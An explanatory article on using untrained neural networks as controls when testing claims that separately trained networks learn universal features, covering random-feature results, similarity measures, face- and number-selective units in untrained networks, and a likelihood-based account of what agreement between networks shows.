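# Untrained networks as controls for claims that neural networks learn universal features

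## Universality claims and the untrained network as a control

An untrained network is a neural network whose weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes, still have their random starting values. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use it as a control. They often find that two separately trained networks resemble each other internally, and they tend to read this as evidence that both reflect something real about the data or the world. But untrained networks can also resemble each other, sometimes a good deal, so a similarity score for two trained networks is hard to interpret until someone has measured the score for the same networks before training.

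### Basic terms

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an object, by passing numbers through a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by its weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule to the sum, such as setting negative sums to zero. The result is the unit's activation for that input. The network's architecture consists of the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, the connections between units and the nonlinear rule, all of which are chosen before the weights have values. In a convolutional network, a small block of weights called a filter slides across the image, so the same weights apply at every position. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words)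 and passes information between positions in the sequence.

To initialize a network, a program fills its weights with random numbers from a distribution the designer chooses. A number called the seed determines which numbers are drawn, so two seeds give two independent networks of the same design. Training then changes the weights in many small steps to improve the network's performance at some objective, such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next token. An untrained network is one that has been initialized but not yet trained.

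A representation is the set of activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs. For 1,000 photographs and a layer of 500 units, it is a table with 1,000 rows and 500 columns. A feature is a property of the input that the activations track, whether through a single unit, a direction (a weighted combination of units) or a dimension that a later analysis extracts. If a unit's activation rises whenever a curved edge appears at a certain angle, the curved edge is the feature. Older computer vision papers use "features" more loosely, to mean whatever numbers a network supplies to a classifier.

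Inductive bias is the preference that a network's design gives it, before and during learning, for some functions or representations over others. The convolutional filter is the usual example. Whatever its weights are, it gives the same response to a dog in the left corner of a picture as to the same dog in the right corner, except that the response appears at a different position.

### Two forms of the universality claim

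A universality claim is a claim that separately trained networks come to share the same features or the same representational structure. The best-known statement of the version about features is in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020): "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." (A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them.) Olah and colleagues had inspected individual units, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and found units that respond to curves and together cover the full range of orientations. They had also found less obvious units that respond to fine texture on one side of their receptive field and smooth texture on the other. Both kinds appeared in other image classifiers with different architectures, and a few such low-level features also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of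 the usual ImageNet photographs of objects.

Olah and colleagues presented universality as a deliberately speculative claim and called their own evidence "anecdotal". They suspected that it was true, but did not know whether a few low-level visual features were the rule or the exception. They also noted a difficulty for any larger study, which is that a correlation between units in two networks does not establish that the networks share a feature. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects a dog's body, for example, will have highly correlated activations even though they track different features. If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could build a kind of "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time and hope that these stop changing every year.

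The second form of the claim concerns the overall structure of representations rather than individual features. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with the training data as the shadows on the wall. The paper also claims that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between inputs "in a more and more alike way".

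For their main measure, Huh and colleagues take each image, list the ten other images whose activations are closest to its own in network A, do the same in network B, and count the images that appear on both lists. The score is the average fraction of images shared, from 0 to 1. They computed it for 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and grouped the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. The models that solved more tasks agreed more with one another. Huh and colleagues then compared language models with vision models on about a thousand Wikipedia images and their captions, giving the captions to the language models and the images to the vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models.

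The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16, and Huh and colleagues left open whether that is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with most of the differences unexplained. Chance would give about 0.01 for any one pair of layers (ten neighbours out of roughly a thousand), so 0.16 is above that level. But the study provides little comparison with untrained networks, which are a different baseline from chance. One of the 78 vision models was a randomly initialized ResNet-50, a standard convolutional design, and the other designs had no untrained counterpart.

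The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend when they used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which uses all pairs of inputs, not only close neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) lists this among the puzzles about the hypothesis, since the link between performance and similarity is limited to the overlap of neighbours. It adds that there is no consensus on what the networks would be converging to.

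Either form of the claim can be true without the other. Rotating a representation changes every column of the table but not which images lie close to which, so two networks may have the same overall structure with no matching units. Two networks might also both contain curve detectors and have little else in common. The feature version seems less exposed to the worry about untrained networks, at least where someone has examined a unit as closely as Olah and colleagues examined theirs. It is hard to see how a random draw would yield a whole family of curve detectors in evenly spaced orientations. A single number that summarizes the similarity of two large tables is more exposed, because many things besides learning can raise it.

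### Five sources of agreement

Two networks can agree for at least five reasons.

1. The inputs. A comparison uses the same photographs or sentences for both networks. Two photographs of the same beach at noon have similar pixels, and most networks will produce similar activations for them for no deeper reason than that.
2. The architecture. Two convolutional networks apply the same kind of operation in the same order, whatever their weights.
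3. The way the weights are drawn. Networks of one design usually start from the same distribution, and the spread of that distribution affects how much of the input survives a passage through many layers.
4. The measure. Some similarity scores come out above zero even for representations that have nothing to do with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for scores such as CKA this false agreement grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, and that the common habit of reporting the best-matching pair of layers pushes it up further.
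5. Learning. Training has moved both networks toward similar solutions.

Only learning supports a universality claim. An untrained network of the same design keeps the inputs, the architecture, the draw of the weights and the measure, and takes learning away. If two untrained networks score 0.6 on some measure and their trained versions score 0.65, then most of the 0.65 needs no learning to explain it. (These two figures are invented for illustration.)

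Another control is the permutation null, which shuffles the inputs of one network and recomputes the score many times. The network's activations for a beach might then be paired with the other network's activations for a kitchen, so the scores show what the measure gives when no correspondence is left. Gröger and colleagues applied this control to the Platonic results and found that the agreement in overall structure largely disappeared while the agreement about neighbours survived. But shuffling destroys the agreement that comes from the inputs and the architecture as well as the agreement that comes from learning, so a result can pass this test easily and still show no more agreement than two untrained networks would.

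Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran both checks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They took 162 models and 22,248 images of everyday objects, broke each model's table of pairwise similarities into 50 dimensions, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. After a correction by shuffling, the scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, against a median ceiling of 0.84 estimated from repeated runs on the same model. Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all scored near the bottom of this range. So the untrained control does not always count against universality. Here it makes the case considerably stronger, because the raw images and the architecture were not enough to produce the recurring dimensions.

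Comparison with an untrained network does not show which part of training was responsible for the features that trained networks share. Training combines data, an objective and an optimization procedure, and two networks trained on the same labelled photographs may agree because of the labels. Mahner and colleagues found that none of the factors they examined (architecture, objective, training data, model size and performance) accounted for the universal dimensions.

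*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot resolve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. An internal state that correlates with dogs usually correlates with fur too, and the correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, fur, or either one. On this view, anyone who accepts the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a representation of reality. Comparison with an untrained network can help show whether learning produced the correlation, but it cannot settle what the state represents.

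### Instruments

Most of the evidence about universality comes from four methods, each of which can also be applied to an untrained network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a representation. A similarity score measures how alike two representations of the same inputs are with a single number. Examples include CKA, the overlap of neighbours, and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' tables of pairwise dissimilarities. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that learns to reconstruct another network's activations using only a few active units at a time, in the hope that each unit, called a latent, tracks one feature. A brain comparison tests how well a network's representation predicts or matches brain recordings made in response to the same images, sounds or sentences.

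### Random filters in object recognition

The control grew out of a surprising result in computer vision, before anyone used it to test universality. *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2009) compared ways of building and training convolutional networks. One network had a single layer of random filters, a pooling step that combined neighbouring responses, and a linear classifier trained to name the object from the output. It averaged 53% accuracy on Caltech101, a collection of photographs in about a hundred object categories. Training the filters as well raised the figure to 54.2%.

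In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) asked why random weights sometimes do so well, and what training contributes when they do. They showed mathematically that convolution and pooling make a unit selective for certain patterns, and insensitive to their exact position, even with random filters. To study the contribution of training, they ran 11 variants of one architecture with both random and trained weights on grayscale versions of two standard image sets: NORB, which contains photographs of toys from many angles, and CIFAR-10, which contains tiny photographs in ten classes.

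Training improved every variant. On CIFAR-10, the best trained network reached 59.5% and the best random one 53.2%, while a classifier working directly on the pixels got 28.2%. Random filters therefore accounted for 25 of the roughly 31 percentage points between raw pixels and the trained network. The comparison slightly favors random weights, because Saxe and colleagues stopped the final stage of training early to save time. Even so, many trained networks did worse than random networks with better filter and pooling sizes.

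Saxe and colleagues also tested how much of this came from convolution by giving each position in the image its own random filter instead of sliding one filter across it. Accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points on NORB and 1.5 on CIFAR-10, but these networks still did significantly better than the pixels alone. The distribution of the random weights didn't affect accuracy as long as it was centred on zero. However, accuracy could vary a lot from one random draw of the weights to another, so they advised averaging over several draws.

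On the standard version of NORB, a network with random weights scored 95.2%. Published systems with trained features had scored between 92.8% and 97.2%. The most similar of these, a trained network with nearly the same architecture, had reached 96.1%, although it had 16 sets of filters and the random network had 48. Without the random network for comparison, readers would have credited the learning algorithm with a result that the architecture could nearly match with random weights.

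Saxe and colleagues therefore suggested that researchers report the performance of random weights alongside that of trained ones, to separate the contribution of the architecture from that of the learning algorithm. Their suggestion concerned accuracy, not agreement between networks. Most of their networks had a single convolutional layer, and they left open how closely random and trained performance would be related in deeper networks.

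## What random weights already produce

Random filters do well in object recognition because random layers generally scramble the individual numbers but mostly keep nearby inputs close together and distant ones far apart. Similarity scores measure this arrangement, so two untrained networks can score as similar simply because both have kept much of the arrangement in the inputs.

### Random projections

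The simplest case is a random projection, a layer of m units with random weights and no nonlinear function. Suppose the weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m, and x and y are two photographs written as lists of pixel values. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, the difference between its outputs for x and y equals its output for x − y. In any one unit, that difference is a random number whose square averages 1/m of the squared distance between the photographs.

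A single unit estimates that distance poorly, since its number may be near zero or far too large. But the squared distance between the two outputs is the sum of these squares over all m units, so the errors mostly cancel. The typical error is a fraction √(2/m) of the true value, or about 3% for 2,000 units.

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma extends this to all pairs of inputs at once. For n inputs and normally distributed weights, one version of the bound is:

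P(any squared distance changes by more than a fraction ε) ≤ n² · exp(−m(ε²/4 − ε³/6))

With 1,000 photographs, 2,000 units and ε = 0.2, the right-hand side is about 0.03, so there is at least a 97% chance that all 499,500 pairs of photographs keep their squared distances to within 20%. The number of units needed does not depend on the number of pixels, and it grows only with the logarithm of the number of photographs. A million photographs would need a little less than twice as many units as a thousand.

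A random projection preserves the arrangement of the inputs but does not improve it. *Learning from Randomly Initialized Neural Network Features* (Amid, Anil and colleagues, 2022) reports that a linear classifier trained on random projections of small photographs was about as accurate as the same classifier trained on the raw pixels.

### The similarity map of a random ReLU layer

Most networks apply a nonlinear rule, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which sets negative sums to zero. Its effect on similarity is easiest to follow with cosine similarity, which is 1 for inputs that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular inputs and −1 for opposite ones.

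Take two inputs of equal length with cosine r. In a unit with random normal weights they produce two sums, and over the random draw these sums follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. After the ReLU, the unit adds to the similarity of the two outputs only if both sums were positive. If each sum has variance σ², the product of the two outputs averages

σ²/(2π) · (√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r))

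and the square of either output averages σ²/2, because the ReLU removes half the cases. In a wide layer the averages over units come close to these expected values. Dividing the first by the second gives the cosine between the two outputs:

g(r) = (√(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r)) / π

After one wide random ReLU layer, the cosine similarity between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to about 0.32 (1/π). The outputs are more alike than the inputs because a ReLU never gives a negative number, so all outputs lie in the same corner of the space. Applying the function that takes the input cosine to the output cosine a second time gives the cosine after a second random layer.

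| Cosine between the inputs | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The slope of the map is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which is positive for every r above −1. The map is therefore increasing, so a pair of photographs with a higher cosine than another pair in the input still has the higher cosine after the layer. The slope is also below 1 for every r below 1, so the gaps between cosines shrink. The gap between the first two rows of the table falls from 0.5 to 0.29 and then to 0.19.

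Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Are Born Biased* that the cosine between two independent random inputs rises towards 1 as the inputs pass through many layers of the map. With tanh, a nonlinear function that treats positive and negative sums symmetrically, the cosine stays at 0 at every depth.

These results are exact only for infinitely wide layers. In a network of finite width, each cosine also has some random error, and after many layers the differences between pairs' cosines can become smaller than that error. A deep untrained network may then change the order of pairs that started out almost equally similar, even though the infinite-width map preserves the order.

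### The same table from different units

The map takes the input cosine and does not depend on the seed. Two wide networks of the same design but with different seeds therefore produce nearly the same table of pairwise similarities for the same 1,000 photographs. With a single layer of 2,000 units, corresponding entries typically differ by 0.02 or 0.03. A score that compares whole tables, such as CKA, can be close to 1 for these two networks even though neither has learned anything.

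Individual units in two untrained networks do not match. The weights of unit 17 in one network are independent of the weights of every unit in the other, so there is no reason for any particular pair to respond to the same photographs. The correlation between their responses is about as likely to be negative as positive. Searching thousands of units for the best match to unit 17 would turn up a correlation above zero, but only because the search picks the highest one.

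Li and colleagues made a similar measurement in transformers. They gave both models in each of about 2,500 freshly initialized pairs the same 10,000 random inputs and computed rank correlations between corresponding outputs. The correlations formed a bell curve centred on zero. The study compared one output dimension at a time, so this result is compatible with the agreement between similarity tables. Random inputs also have much less similarity structure for a network to preserve than photographs and sentences do.

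The two forms of the universality claim therefore have different baselines. Untrained networks should score about zero on average when units are matched by position. Their score for overall structure can be anywhere up to almost 1, depending on the inputs, width and depth, so that baseline has to be measured.

### Token preferences in untrained transformers

Li and colleagues mainly study a bias in the output of untrained transformers. They fed small untrained models sequences of random tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 and recorded which token each model predicted as most likely to come next. If an untrained model had no structure, its predictions would be spread roughly evenly over the vocabulary. In a model based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the token it predicted most often came up 58.5 times as often as the most frequent token in a purely random sample.

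An untrained language model can favour one token as its prediction, and which token it favours depends on the random seed. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, one seed made token number 23,062 the top prediction for 6.35% of sequences of 1,024 tokens, while another made token 20,694 the top prediction for 10.2% of them. Li and colleagues kept the weights that link tokens to activations fixed across seeds, so the difference must come from the layers in between. They describe the preference as robust across architectures, but in models built like Meta's LLaMA-2 it was statistically detectable but very small, with the favoured token being the top prediction only 6 to 9 times in 10,000.

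Each transformer block contains an attention step, which mixes information between positions, and a small network that processes each position separately. In GPT-2, this small network uses a smoother relative of the ReLU as its activation function. Like the ReLU, this function is asymmetric, so it pushes the representations of unrelated sequences towards a common direction. The random weights determine that direction, and the untrained network most often predicts the tokens that happen to lie along it.

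Li and colleagues removed one kind of step at a time to find which was responsible, and measured the average cosine between the final representations of unrelated inputs. It was about 0.0001 with attention alone, 0.25 with the small networks alone, and 0.46 with both. Attention amplifies the contraction that the small networks start, because at initialization it roughly averages over all earlier positions. This averaging cancels what is specific to each position and keeps what they have in common. In a simplified model with one ReLU layer followed by an average over T positions, the cosine is T/(T + π − 1), which is 0.98 for 128 positions.

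Some trace of a network's random initial weights survives training. Li and colleagues trained four models from different seeds on the same roughly 10 billion tokens of web text, in the same order. Each trained model's responses to random inputs still correlated with those of its own untrained version, but not with those of the other three untrained versions. The correlations were small but statistically significant at the 1% level for all four seeds. So two trained networks differ partly because they started from different random weights.

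Many trained language models direct a large share of their attention to the first token of a text, whatever it is. Researchers call that token an attention sink, and the study also traces this pattern back to the architecture. At initialization, the output of attention at position i is roughly an average of i independent values, so its variance is 1/i of the variance at the first position, and the first token stands out before training.

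Li and colleagues trained a small LLaMA-style model with a correction that evens out this variance. Attention sinks almost disappeared, and the model predicted text about as well as the uncorrected one. The correction stayed in place throughout training, so the experiment is better evidence about the averaging built into attention than about the starting weights.

Attention sinks also show a limit of the untrained control. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so it would have no sinks. Comparing it with a trained model would show that sinks appear during training, but not that they reflect something about language.

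### What convolution and pooling add

A fully connected random layer treats pixels as an unordered list. Convolution and pooling do more, and the analysis by Saxe and colleagues explains why. Suppose one filter slides across an image, and a pooling step squares its responses and adds them over all positions. Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns with different frequencies and orientations. Convolution multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor that depends only on the filter. If the image wraps around at its edges, the pooled response is, up to a constant,

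Σ |F(k)|² · |X(k)|²

where |X(k)| is the strength of wave k in the image and |F(k)| is the filter's factor for that wave.

Among images with the same total energy, the unit responds most to one that consists only of the wave its filter multiplies by the largest factor. Almost any random filter has larger factors for some waves than for others, so the unit is selective for a frequency without any learning. For example, a one-dimensional filter with two weights, a and b, has a squared factor of a² + b² + 2ab·cos ω at frequency ω. If the weights have the same sign, this is largest at ω = 0, and the unit responds most to even brightness. If they have opposite signs, it is largest at the highest frequency, and the unit responds most to fine alternating stripes. A random draw gives each case half the time. Longer filters can peak at any frequency in between.

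The tolerance to shifts comes from the same formula. Shifting an image moves the crests of its waves but leaves their strengths unchanged, so the pooled response stays the same. Real networks pool over small neighbourhoods and usually take the maximum instead of a sum of squares, so they tolerate only small shifts, and only approximately. Even so, two photographs of a striped shirt, one shifted by half a stripe, can look like opposites when compared pixel by pixel but nearly identical after random filters and pooling. Every untrained network of this design tolerates shifts in the same way, so convolution raises the agreement between them without any learning.

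*Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2018) also shows how much a convolutional architecture contributes. The method starts with a convolutional network that has random weights and a fixed random input, then adjusts the weights until the output resembles a single damaged photograph. The network reproduces the natural content of the photograph sooner than the noise, so stopping early yields a cleaned-up picture. Because the method uses no other photographs, any information it adds about natural images must come from the architecture and the fitting procedure. However, the weights do change, so the result is evidence more about inductive bias than about random weights.

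### Random features for classification

Amid and colleagues tested a wider range of architectures. To build each representation, they gave the network a single output, drew random weights, recorded the output for every image, and repeated the process with new weights. With 3,072 draws, each image has 3,072 random features, as many as there are values in a 32-by-32 colour image, so any gain over the raw pixels can't come from having more features.

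The average of f(x)·f(y) over all possible draws of the weights, where f(x) is the network's output for image x, is a fixed measure of how similar x and y are. It depends on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, but not on any seed. Thousands of draws are useful because they approximate this average, which plays the same role as the ReLU map for architectures with no known simple formula.

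On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a linear classifier did better on random features from every architecture tested than on raw pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, accuracy was low in both cases, but it was higher with 4,096 random features from ResNet-18, a convolutional network (10.3%), than with about 150,000 pixel values (3.4%).

On CIFAR, architectures with better random features also tended to perform better after training, at least when the training set was not enlarged with cropped and flipped copies, as it usually is. Amid and colleagues also found that for several classes, such as horses, the nearest other classes were the same in the classifier built on random features and in the fully trained network. They conjecture that training enhances an initial representation that the architecture supplies.

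The evidence for this conjecture is suggestive but limited. The classifier on top of the random features was trained on the labels, which may explain some of the resemblance between classes. The ranking of architectures by their random features also failed to match trained performance in one case. Removing ResNet-18's skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, made the random features worse, but a variant with a different initialization and nonlinearity performed better without them once trained. The evidence also comes from thousands of separate networks, whereas most comparisons use a single untrained network.

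### Simple functions

We can also ask what kind of function a random network computes. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many small networks, evaluated each network on a regular grid of inputs, and measured how complicated the result was. When a network takes two numbers as input, its outputs on the grid can be displayed as a grayscale picture. The picture is smooth if the function varies slowly and looks more like static if it varies quickly.

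The main measure of complexity is the average frequency of the waves that make up the function, weighted by each wave's strength. A second measure uses polynomials in place of waves, and a third is based on how well the outputs compress. The three measures largely agreed. In ReLU networks, practically every random draw of weights gave a simple function, whatever the depth or the size of the weights. A ReLU network can represent complicated functions, but only with precisely adjusted weights, which a random draw almost never produces.

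Random networks' preference for low-frequency functions comes from particular components, not from neural networks in general. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, the networks computed much more complicated functions as depth or weight size increased. Skip connections reduced complexity, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying activations with one another, as attention does, increased complexity. Teney and colleagues built a network with no preference for low frequencies, and its random functions looked like white noise. They could train it, but it was practically useless.

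Untrained transformers showed a similar pattern. Teney and colleagues gave an untrained GPT-2 one random token and had it generate 100 more, always taking the most likely next token. They repeated this for 1,000 draws of the weights, and the sequences were relatively simple and repetitive. Changing the activation function to ReLU made them simpler, and changing it to tanh made them more complex. This fits the contraction that Li and colleagues describe, which is strong for ReLU and absent for tanh, though neither study tested the connection directly.

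Untrained networks agree because they share a bias toward simple functions. If two networks both compute slowly varying functions, nearby inputs will have nearby outputs in both. This bias persists during training. Teney and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a sum of integers leaves a small remainder when divided by M. With a lower M, the correct answer alternates faster as the sum increases. A ReLU network learned only the slowest version of the task. It could reach perfect training accuracy on the faster versions and still fail on new examples. Some networks with other activation functions succeeded on those versions once their activations had the right scale.

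Teney and colleagues tested whether trained networks are simple because they start out simple. They started a ReLU-type design from weights that computed a complicated function, and training still didn't lead to a complicated solution. They conclude that the architecture shapes both the untrained function and the trained one. This matters for claims of universality because two trained networks may share a solution partly because their common design makes other solutions hard to reach. Subtracting the untrained score would not remove that part of the similarity. Most of these experiments used small networks and simple inputs, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to large models.

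### Units selective for numbers and faces

The results above concern whole representations, so they don't settle whether individual units need training before they respond to anything meaningful. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reports that a network trained only to recognize objects contains units tuned to the number of items in a picture. A tuned unit responds most strongly to one number, say four dots, and less to numbers further away. This might suggest that learning to recognize objects produces a sense of number as a by-product.

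Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, tested whether number-selective units require learning. They took a trained AlexNet, an early image classifier with five convolutional layers, and randomly shuffled the weights within each layer. They still found number-selective units when they showed the network pictures of 1 to 30 dots, in three sets designed to separate number from other visual cues. Shuffling destroys the learned filters but keeps the learned distribution of weight values, so the network is, strictly speaking, re-randomized rather than untrained.

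Random weights could produce units tuned to a particular number of dots through a simple mechanism. In a random layer, some units respond more as dots are added and others respond less. A unit in the next layer that happens to combine the two kinds in the right proportions will respond most to some number in between.

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues at the same laboratory initialized AlexNet with random weights 100 times. They showed each network grayscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of other objects, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (P < 0.001, rank-sum test). In the fifth layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) were face-selective, with a standard deviation of 63 units across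 networks.

The average of 250 face-selective units is roughly ten times what chance would produce. Baek and colleagues tested 43,264 units at P < 0.001 without correcting for the number of tests, so about 43 should pass by chance, and only about half of those would favour faces. Units that share a filter are not independent, but this affects how much the chance count varies, not its average. In the first two layers, by contrast, only 0.008% and 0.047% of units passed, no more than chance would produce.

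Testing the selected units on new pictures is a better way to check whether they passed by luck. Baek and colleagues used four sets of faces that had played no part in the selection, including computer-generated ones, and the units again responded more to faces than to other objects. Units that had passed by luck would not be expected to do this. The units also responded less to scrambled faces, and to distorted faces that kept only the texture, than to intact ones, so they were not simply responding to an eye or a patch of skin.

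Baek and colleagues also reconstructed the images that excite these units most, and the results had a face-like layout. One of their two methods used an image generator trained on natural photographs, so the layout could have come from the generator. The other method built the images from random bright and dark blobs and gave a similar result.

Baek and colleagues varied the spread of the weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value, and the number of face units hardly changed. They took this as a sign of robustness, but it is partly a mathematical consequence of scaling the weights. In a ReLU network without biases (constants added to each sum), doubling all the weights in a layer doubles every response and leaves the ranking of the pictures unchanged.

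Chance probably explains the face units in a loose sense, though not in the statistical sense. Tens of thousands of random units each respond to a different combination of image properties, and some of these combinations will be more common in faces than in other pictures. The same should hold for any category whose members look alike, and Baek and colleagues also found units selective for other kinds of objects.

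These face-selective units meet a much lower standard than the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues examined, because a unit can respond more to faces on average and still respond strongly to many other things. But a universality study that only counts selective units in two trained networks would still need to know how many there were before training, since untrained networks already contain some.

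### Subnetworks in random weights

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou et al., 2019) and *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan et al., 2020) show that choosing the right connections to keep in a randomly weighted network can leave a subnetwork that classifies images far better than chance. Both studies left every weight at its random starting value.

Choosing which connections to keep in a randomly weighted network is a form of training. Ramanujan and colleagues give every connection a score, keep the connections with the highest scores, and use labelled images to improve the scores, much as ordinary training improves weights. Even a network with 100 connections has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subnetworks, about 10³⁰, and the labels determine which one the search returns. The list of kept connections therefore holds all the information about the task that ordinary training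 would store in the weights.

Other parts of a network can also absorb this information. Amid and colleagues note that researchers studying the expressive power of random features in CNNs get reasonable accuracy from a random ResNet by training only the settings of its normalization steps.

*Learning to Act through Evolution of Neural Diversity in Random Neural Networks* (2023) leaves all connections between units random and optimizes each unit's response curve. Some of the resulting curves oscillated and others had extra peaks, and the network could steer a simulated racing car.

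A network with random weights is therefore not always untrained. It is an untrained control only if no part of the system, including the list of connections and the response curves, depends on the data or the task. The face units are a borderline case by this standard. The weights in Baek and colleagues' networks did not depend on faces, but the researchers used labelled pictures to pick 250 of the 43,264 units, so a face detector built on those units depends on that selection as well as on the random weights.

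## The argument from agreement to learned features

Two untrained networks can produce nearly the same table of similarities for a set of photographs. How much this matters for universality depends on the argument that leads from agreement to shared learning. Papers rarely write the argument out, but it seems to go like this:

1. Two networks agree: they have matching features, or they score highly on a measure of similarity.
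2. Researchers trained the networks separately.
3. Agreement of this kind would be unlikely unless both networks had learned the same structure.
4. So both networks probably learned the same structure.

Researchers can measure whether the networks agree, and they can check the training records to confirm that nobody copied one network from the other. However, many language models now learn partly from text that other models wrote, so separate training is a matter of degree. The argument depends mostly on the improbability premise, the claim that agreement would be unlikely without shared learning. Researchers can test this premise by measuring how often untrained networks agree, since those networks have learned nothing.

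### Matches and common causes

Philosophers have long discussed this kind of inference. In *Common Cause Explanation* (1984, online 2022), Sober attributes to Bertrand Russell, Hans Reichenbach and Wesley Salmon the principle that we should explain matching events by a common cause rather than by coincidence. Salmon used the principle to argue for a version of scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe a world that exists independently of them. The Platonic hypothesis involves a similar inference, from matching representations to a shared reality.

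But some matches would have been likely anyway. In *Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry*, Sober and Steel (2015) consider this problem in evolution, asking how strongly a trait shared by two species supports the hypothesis that they have a common ancestor over the hypothesis that they have separate ancestors. They use Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, under which an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly.

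Suppose a species has the trait with probability p under either hypothesis. Two species with separate ancestors then both have it with probability p². Two with a very recent common ancestor almost certainly match, so both have it with probability close to p. Sharing the trait therefore multiplies the odds of common ancestry by about 1/p, which is 100 if p is 0.01 but only 1.1 if p is 0.9. For an older ancestor, one simple model gives a factor of 1 + ((1 − p)/p)·e^(−2rt), where t is the time since the ancestor lived and r is the rate at which the trait changes.

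Darwin's example was the body shape of whales and fish. Swimming favours a streamlined body with fin-like limbs even in unrelated animals, so their resemblance is almost no evidence of common descent. The shared arrangement of bones in the human hand, the bat's wing and the porpoise's fin looks like much better evidence.

The biologist wants to establish inheritance and has to rule out adaptation to similar conditions. Defenders of a universality claim about neural networks have the reverse task. They want to establish that training led both networks to the same structure, which is something like adaptation. They have to rule out that the structure came from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights that both networks had before training, which is closer to inheritance. The comparison of probabilities works the same way in both cases.

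### A worked example

Suppose a researcher chooses a threshold for some similarity score in advance and counts two networks as agreeing if they score above it. She believes that two networks pass with probability 0.9 if they have learned the same structure, and with probability 0.05 if they haven't. Before she sees the score, she considers the two possibilities equally likely. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented.)

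If 100 out of 200 pairs of trained networks have learned the same structure, we would expect 90 of those 100 to pass, along with 5 of the other 100. So 90 of the 95 pairs that pass would have learned the same structure, and passing raises the probability of shared learning from 50% to about 95%.

The researcher then runs the untrained control and finds that 80 of 100 untrained pairs pass. If she replaces 0.05 with 0.8, the expected number of passes among the pairs without shared learning rises from 5 to 80. Now only 90 of 170 passing pairs have learned the same structure, or about 53%. The trained networks' score has not changed, but it is now hardly evidence of shared learning.

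In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × P(agreement | shared learning) / P(agreement | no shared learning)

The ratio is 18 in the first case and 1.125 in the second. The table keeps P(agreement | shared learning) at 0.9 and varies the other probability, for one researcher who starts at 50% and another who starts at 10%.

| P(agreement without shared learning) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
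|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 10% |

As the bottom rows show, a high pass rate among untrained networks leaves researchers about as confident in shared learning as they were at the start. It removes a reason to believe in shared learning but isn't evidence against it.

A figure like 0.05 could easily come from the wrong comparison, for instance if the researcher set her threshold so that only 5% of shuffled pairings pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the harder cases in interpretability research as those where an effect is large relative to chance but not relative to a randomized network. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people in a dead salmon.)

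The example also leaves out three complications. One is that 0.8 is a probability, not a similarity score, and whether a pair counts as agreeing depends on the threshold we choose. Suppose every untrained pair scores between 0.58 and 0.62, and the trained pair scores 0.65. If agreement means a score above 0.5, all the pairs agree, and the trained pair's agreement is no evidence of learning. If it means a score of 0.65 or more, only the trained pair agrees, which is good evidence that training raised the score. Both descriptions are correct, but only the difference that training made can support a claim about what the networks learned.

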